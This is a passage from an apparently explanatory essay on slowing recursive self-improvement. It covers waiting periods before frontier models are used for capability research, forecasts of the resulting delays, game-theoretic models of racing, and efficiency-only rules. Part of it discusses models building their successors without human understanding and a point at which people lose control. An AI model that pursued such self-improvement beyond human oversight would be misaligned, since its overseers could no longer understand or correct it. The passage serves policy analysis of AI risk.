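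Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving the capabilities of later models. Amodei would like a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The aim is to prevent "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

Lifland estimates that a consistent 14-day wait at Anthropic would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. The total delay is longer than a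 single wait because the wait applies to each successive AI model, but it is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These forecasts share a model, so their agreement does not make them much more reliable. A rougher calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) also gives a short delay, 84 days. It assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before people lose control, and that no progress happens during each 14-day wait. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, and objects that it has not unilaterally adopted even the longer wait.

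The effect of a waiting period also depends on what counts as capability research. Amodei describes RSI as a spectrum whose "mundane" end includes making chips' mathematical operations more efficient. Exempting such work would let a new model spend its first 14 days speeding up the code that will train its successor, but including it would extend the wait to far more of a company's engineering.

### Deciding whether to start

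Many people describe the race towards RSI as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which each side does best by going ahead but both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer tests this with a simple game. Two parties each decide whether to start RSI. Starting brings a party a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of *r* to both. If both start, the damage adds up. Each cell gives the first party's result, then the second's:

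| | Second starts | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
| First starts | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| First does not | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other party does, starting changes a party's own result by 1 − *r*. Each will therefore start if *r* is below 1. Both would prefer that nobody started if 1 − 2*r* is negative, which means that *r* is above ½. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *r* is between ½ and 1. Conitzer works through three cases:

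| Damage *r* | Both start | Only one starts (starter, other) | What each party does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | ½ each | ¾, −¼ | Starts, and both gain |
| ¾ | −½ each | ¼, −¾ | Starts, and both lose |
| 1½ | −2 each | −½, −1½ | Does not start |

In the last case, a party that starts harms itself, so no agreement is needed. Conitzer notes that most people at the October event would set *r* even higher.

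However, two attempts are no more dangerous than one if RSI is either certain to end in catastrophe or certain not to, and nobody knows which. In that case, at *r* = 1½, a party that expects the other to hold back should also hold back, because starting would lower its result from 0 to −½. If it expects the other to start, it should start too, because that raises its result from −1½ to −½. Both parties holding back and both starting are therefore stable outcomes, a situation game theorists call a Stag Hunt.

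Conitzer compares it to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived alone. But if one expects the other to light candles anyway, giving up their own will not save the house. They might have got into this position gradually, by lighting small candles for years before the shops began to sell only large ones.

The truth is probably between these two versions. If a second attempt adds half as much damage as the first, the same algebra shows that the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between ⅔ and 1, and a Stag Hunt when *r* is between 1 and 2. Neither party starts when *r* is above 2.

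An agreement needs penalties in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side gains by breaking it, whereas in a Stag Hunt each side mainly needs confidence that the other will hold back. One way to build that confidence is a conditional pause, which Irving (2026) defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A company stops capability research, moves its staff to safety and products, and resumes if others do not follow. Irving concedes that this requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which they seldom do.

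### An efficiency-only rule under competition

An efficiency-only rule would add a middle option to Conitzer's game. In the version where damage adds up and *r* = ¾, efficiency-only improvement might, for example, bring a party a benefit of 0.3 and cause damage of 0.1 to both. If both followed the rule, each would get 0.1, compared with 0 for doing nothing and −0.5 for an open race. But a party that broke the rule while the other followed it would get 0.15.

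Breaking the rule therefore gains only 0.05, compared with 0.25 for breaking an agreement not to start at all, so a smaller penalty would be enough to enforce the rule. These numbers are invented, and the advantage depends on them. If the permitted savings brought a benefit of only 0.1, breaking the rule would also gain 0.25.

As a rough estimate from METR's figures, Anthropic's progress would fall from about 2 to about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's extra help. Suppose one company gave up all of that help with capability and an equal rival kept it. After a year, the first company would have made 60% as much progress as the rival, leaving it nearly five months behind. The industry's leaders are a few months apart, so it could lose its place among them. The gap would be smaller if its researchers could still use AI as an assistant, and larger as AI took over more of the work.

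The company could avoid most of this loss without openly abandoning the rule. It could allow larger changes in behaviour, classify better training methods as efficiency gains, or give the freed chips to the people building its next model. Competition would push companies towards the loosest version of the rule, which disadvantages a company least and does least to slow the growth of capability.

Some people think a careful company should not accept such a handicap. The writer Scott Alexander wants to keep open the option of careful companies staying ahead of careless ones and using their lead for safety work. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this is equivalent to an openly nationalistic race, because in both cases each side justifies accelerating by saying it is the good one. A company that followed Alexander's plan would reject an efficiency-only rule unless its rivals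 accepted it too.

Amodei expects good practices to spread by another route, recruiting. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to take an interest in the practice. An efficiency-only rule might spread this way if it attracted researchers, but it could also drive them away if it made a company's models worse than its rivals'. Amodei acknowledges that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

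He also rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. An efficiency-only rule would be hard to include in such an agreement. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but to confirm that a change only saved computation, they would have to run the old and new models side by side. Few governments would give a rival's inspectors that access to their best AI.
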